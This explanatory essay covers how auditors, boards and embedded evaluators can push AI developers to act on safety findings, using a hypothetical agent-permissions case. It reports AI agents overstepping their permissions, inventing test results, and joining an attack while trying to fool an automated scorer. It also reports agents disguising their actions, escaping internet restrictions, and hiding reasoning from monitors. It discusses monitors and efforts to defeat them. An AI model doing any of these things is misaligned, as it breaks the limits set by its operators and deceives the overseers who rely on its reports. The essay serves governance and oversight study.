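Pension and index funds may want more caution about smaller disasters than a shareholder who owns only the AI developer. They own shares in thousands of companies, so if the developer damages the others, the funds pay for part of it. Many of these funds are likely to hold Anthropic, which could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index within weeks of its listing. But they wouldn't pay for harm to people who own no shares, and they can't outvote the founders.

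Some of Anthropic's other investors have a direct interest in speed. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together invested $26 billion alongside the listing. Several of them supply the chips or computing power that Anthropic needs, so they also earn money when it trains more models. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Wang and Soni report that the company told investors that its revenue depends on new models and that frequent, overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier. Its spending commitments therefore give executives a reason to release on time even without pressure from investors.

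Anthropic warned investors that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It acted on that warning eleven days after the listing, when Dario Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks in pretraining. Shareholders who disliked this could sell their shares, but they had no vote that could stop it.

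The founders' control thus protects cautious decisions as well as reckless ones, so its value depends on what the founders want. At a company like this, the researcher would probably do better to approach the board than the shareholders. An independent trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the board has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If that's right, she shouldn't assume these directors will know why an agent's tendency to look for another route when its tools fail justifies a delay.

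## Using auditors and following findings through to action

Directors who can't judge an agent's behaviour themselves can rely on auditors, whose job is to check what executives tell them. An executive can acknowledge a concern and then forget it, but once an auditor records it as a finding, it stays open until someone fixes the problem or signs a statement accepting it.

### The parts of an audit finding

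Suppose the researcher has told the executive, "The agent sometimes ignores its permissions, and I don't think we're ready to launch." The executive can agree and still do nothing. An auditor with the same log would write something more like this (the policy and job titles are invented, like the rest of the case).

| Part | In the permissions case |
|---|---|
| Evidence | In 40,000 test runs, the agent opened folders outside its permitted list three times. One held customer records. Each time, a permitted tool had failed first. |
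| Criterion | Company policy: an agent opens only the folders that the customer has listed. |
| Severity rating | High, because the policy gives that rating to any access to customer data. |
| Responsible person | The head of the agent product |
| Deadline | Before the release, unless the head of product accepts the risk in writing |
| Retest | No unauthorised actions in 40,000 new runs with failing tools, including kinds of task the engineers haven't seen |
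| Report to the board | The finding goes to the safety committee now, and the retest result follows. |

The criterion probably makes the most difference. With it, the executive and the researcher need only agree that the agent broke a rule the company wrote, instead of arguing about whether three events in 40,000 are serious. The named person and the deadline make it harder to agree with a finding but assign no one to act on it.

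The company can still launch on time, but a named person has to accept the risk. Under professional standards for internal auditors, the head of audit should take the matter to the board if managers seem to have accepted too much risk.

This format needs a rule to measure against. If the company has no policy on agents that make up test results, an auditor can't record a breach. The auditor can report the missing policy instead, but managers may then write a policy and change nothing else.

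The researcher can use the format for her memo, but she lacks an auditor's independence, and an executive may ask who authorised her to set a deadline. She could leave the deadline and the responsible person blank and ask the executive to fill them in during the meeting.

### Internal audit, external audit and technical evaluation

People use "audit" for several activities with different purposes. In corporate governance, internal audit is a team inside the company that evaluates how well it manages risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that this team is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. The team would ask why the company's normal release process hadn't brought the permissions problem to an executive.

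In an external audit, an outsider checks the company against criteria set in advance, as an accounting firm checks accounts against an accounting standard. For example, the auditor might check whether the company kept its published promises about agents.

A technical evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that provide evidence about safety claims. For example, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Such an evaluation can show that an agent leaves its permitted folders, but it doesn't by itself oblige anyone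 to respond.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide what an audit covers into three levels: the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), and governance (such as who can stop a release). Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid longer, because decision rights change less often than models do. A rule that every version must pass a retest could therefore last for years, even though this month's agent passing is weak evidence about the next version.

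### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett notes that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report, for example by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

Schuett expects internal auditors to benefit AI developers in three ways. The auditors could find weak practices, such as developers testing their own models and playing down worrying results. They could also give directors a more accurate picture before a high-stakes decision, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it threatens to fire the engineer. An internal auditor could take the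 case to the board without sensitive information leaving the company.

Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction and could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers may find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, so a team could follow the procedure correctly and still miss a problem.

He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger controls. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these links don't show how much an audit team would achieve at an AI developer. His proposal is most promising where directors would act if they knew more. It does little to answer the objection from incentives if the board wants the launch as much as the executives do.

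Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had such a team. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal audit. A company may have auditors that its policy doesn't mention, so the scores reflect commitments rather than practice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some pressure. According to Gomez and colleagues, it requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But signatories can choose how to organise this.

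### How managers respond to auditors

Auditors also have to persuade people. Fanning and Piercey (2014), in *Internal auditors' use of interpersonal likability, arguments, and accounting information*, varied how likable an internal auditor was, how well the information supported the auditor's position, and whether the auditor organised that information by theme. The study recruited 133 managers and other business participants, according to a summary, *How internal auditors influence managers*.

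Managers agreed more with an auditor who was likable and also organised the argument by theme, even when the information gave the auditor's position relatively little support. The researcher could therefore group her three cases under one heading, "the agent looks for another route when a tool fails", instead of listing them by date. But this could also persuade an executive of a pattern that isn't there, which is another reason to test the suspected cause before the meeting.

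In two further experiments, Brown and Fanning, in *The joint effects of internal auditors' approach and persuasion tactics*, compared auditors who behaved like a "coach" with auditors who behaved like a "police officer". They also examined what happens when the auditor does the manager a professional favour, such as waiving a routine investigation of an error too small to matter. In accounting, there are agreed ways to judge this. With a new kind of model, a small error might be the first sign of a large problem, so it would be risky for a safety auditor to earn goodwill this way.

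These experiments are closer to the researcher's situation than most framing research, because they put business people in the position of receiving unwelcome professional advice. But they concern accounting decisions, and Fanning and Piercey measured agreement, which is an early step towards fixing a problem.

### Whether severity ratings speed up repairs

The best evidence on this comes from software security, where organisations have far more flaws than they can fix. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a deadline. CISA said in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems exposed to the internet. Bitsight, which rates organisations' security, reported in 2024 that organisations in general took a median of 174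 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix other flaws.

The list combines a label with proof that attackers use the flaw and, for federal agencies, a legal duty, so these figures don't show how much the label contributes. Even for listed flaws, the median of 174 days would be far too slow for a launch in three weeks.

A rating can also speed up the wrong repairs. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci (2014) compared severity scores with records of real attacks and found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score reduced risk about as much as picking flaws at random. A working demonstration was a much better guide to which flaws to fix. So the researcher should support the finding with the recording of the agent opening the folder, rather than rely on a "high" rating.

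Formal tracking doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed either. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, follows up on its recommendations for four years, and agencies typically carry out about three quarters of them in that time.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of an AI developer so far followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice when they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The three investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted to an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and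 reasoning.

The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Knowing this is more useful to managers than knowing that a break-in happened, because it points to a cause in the design of the test. But the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

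METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It also admitted that, while drafting and editing, it had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, and the admission makes the report easier to trust, but an investigator that depends on companies for future invitations is not fully independent.

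The report did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, so it provided evidence for a finding but did not name a responsible person, set a deadline or include a retest. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that a full investigation should also examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes.

A later project came closer to a retest. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results on 22 October. OpenAI had extended this kind of monitoring after the attack, so the exercise tested both whether a control existed and whether it worked.

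Repeated reviews also let outsiders check whether developers followed their advice. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* advised Anthropic to survey more staff about their use of its models and to frame the questions differently. In November, METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next risk report.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this would matter. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it.

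The companies then had to agree on terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with decide their own conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

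Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice.
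- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This counts as action, since outsiders with access to unreleased models are harder to ignore than a statement of support. But it is narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*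 (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet the September pledge.

The terms directly affect someone with a permissions log. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential.

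Contacting evaluators informally may put a researcher's job at risk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The researcher should get written permission before she shares anything.

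### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators argued against significant commercial ties of this kind in an open letter.

There is unusually good evidence that such ties matter. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

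The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether payment, selection or rechecking mattered most. The problem is probably worse for AI, because a judgement about whether a model is deceptive is harder to verify than a pollution reading, which makes bias harder to catch. METR removes one source of pressure by refusing payment, but the developer still decides whether to give it access.

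### The White House accord and Illinois SB 315

On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. These could provide most of what a company needs to act on an audit finding: someone to write it, managers who have to answer it, and directors who hear about it. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

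The accord has already had some influence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four assessors partly as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. But OpenAI had made its own pledge more than two weeks before signing, so the accord can't be the only reason.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities that had voluntarily promised to monitor their own compliance with clean air law. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had poor records. This suggests that the accord will work best at companies that regulators already watch, and least well at companies with poor records, which need it most.

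Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring audits, but only from 2028. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of about one major model release every 110 days. At that pace, developers will release at least three more major models before the requirement starts. Until then, an employee can ask which external auditor the company has chosen under the accord, and whether that auditor will see the permissions finding.

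### Signs that managers have acted

Managers can learn about a problem from a good audit and still not change the agent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A researcher can look for a few signs that her findings influenced a decision.

| Sign | In the permissions case | How it can mislead |
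|---|---|---|
| A recorded decision | The minutes name the person who will hold the release until the retest | The minutes only record that managers "noted" the concern |
| A budget | Two engineers stop other work for a month | They keep their old deadlines as well |
| A changed release date | The launch moves back three weeks | The launch was already running late |
| A passed retest | No unauthorised actions in 40,000 new runs | Engineers trained the agent on the same tasks |

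OpenAI faced a problem much like the researcher's with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model publicly in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the release.

Companies give up a lot when they cancel a release, so this decision is strong evidence of action. It is weaker evidence that test results alone can stop a launch, because one of OpenAI's agents had got past internet restrictions about a week earlier, which may also have influenced the decision. The model remained inside the company, where it could still cause harm. If OpenAI later releases this model or a successor, passing a retest would show that the problem is gone, provided that the company hasn't relaxed the standard.

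Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Schuett predicted that employees would have strong incentives to conclude that safeguards were adequate, since a pause would be so costly. In February 2026, Anthropic changed the promise itself, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

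An auditor checking the same model against the policy could have recorded a breach in January and none in March. The revision may still have been reasonable. A company that stops alone may just fall behind less careful rivals, and an open change is more honest than a promise that managers quietly ignore. Anthropic also delayed pretraining in November, which showed that it would sometimes slow down anyway. But Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment unless companies publish what they changed and why. The researcher should therefore record the date and exact wording of the rule she relies on.

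### What auditors can and can't check

Auditors test written claims, which gives companies a reason to write claims that are easy to meet. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied use phrases such as "may consider" in their safety policies for major steps like pausing development, and a company can hardly break a promise to consider something. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, so an audit against their policies would probably miss such risks.

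This can produce decoupling, a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does. Schuett mentions an old worry that being seen to have an external audit may matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than what the auditor finds. A board could receive a clean report on a permissions policy that covers folders but not databases.

AI models may also tamper with the evidence, which is a less familiar problem. In the records METR examined, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of cases, though only on a small scale. People with knowledge of the most advanced internal models told Mills that some of these models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the humans monitoring them. An auditor who reads only the agent's own account may therefore approve a test that did not happen as described.

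A small random recheck would probably miss the results that the agent made up in five of 10,000 safety tests. An auditor who rechecked 100 tests at random would have about a 5% chance of finding even one invented result, and would need to recheck about 4,500 to have a 95% chance. But the agent invented results only when a tool failed. If the researcher tells the auditor this, and separate system logs show which tools failed, the auditor can recheck just those tests and should find all five.
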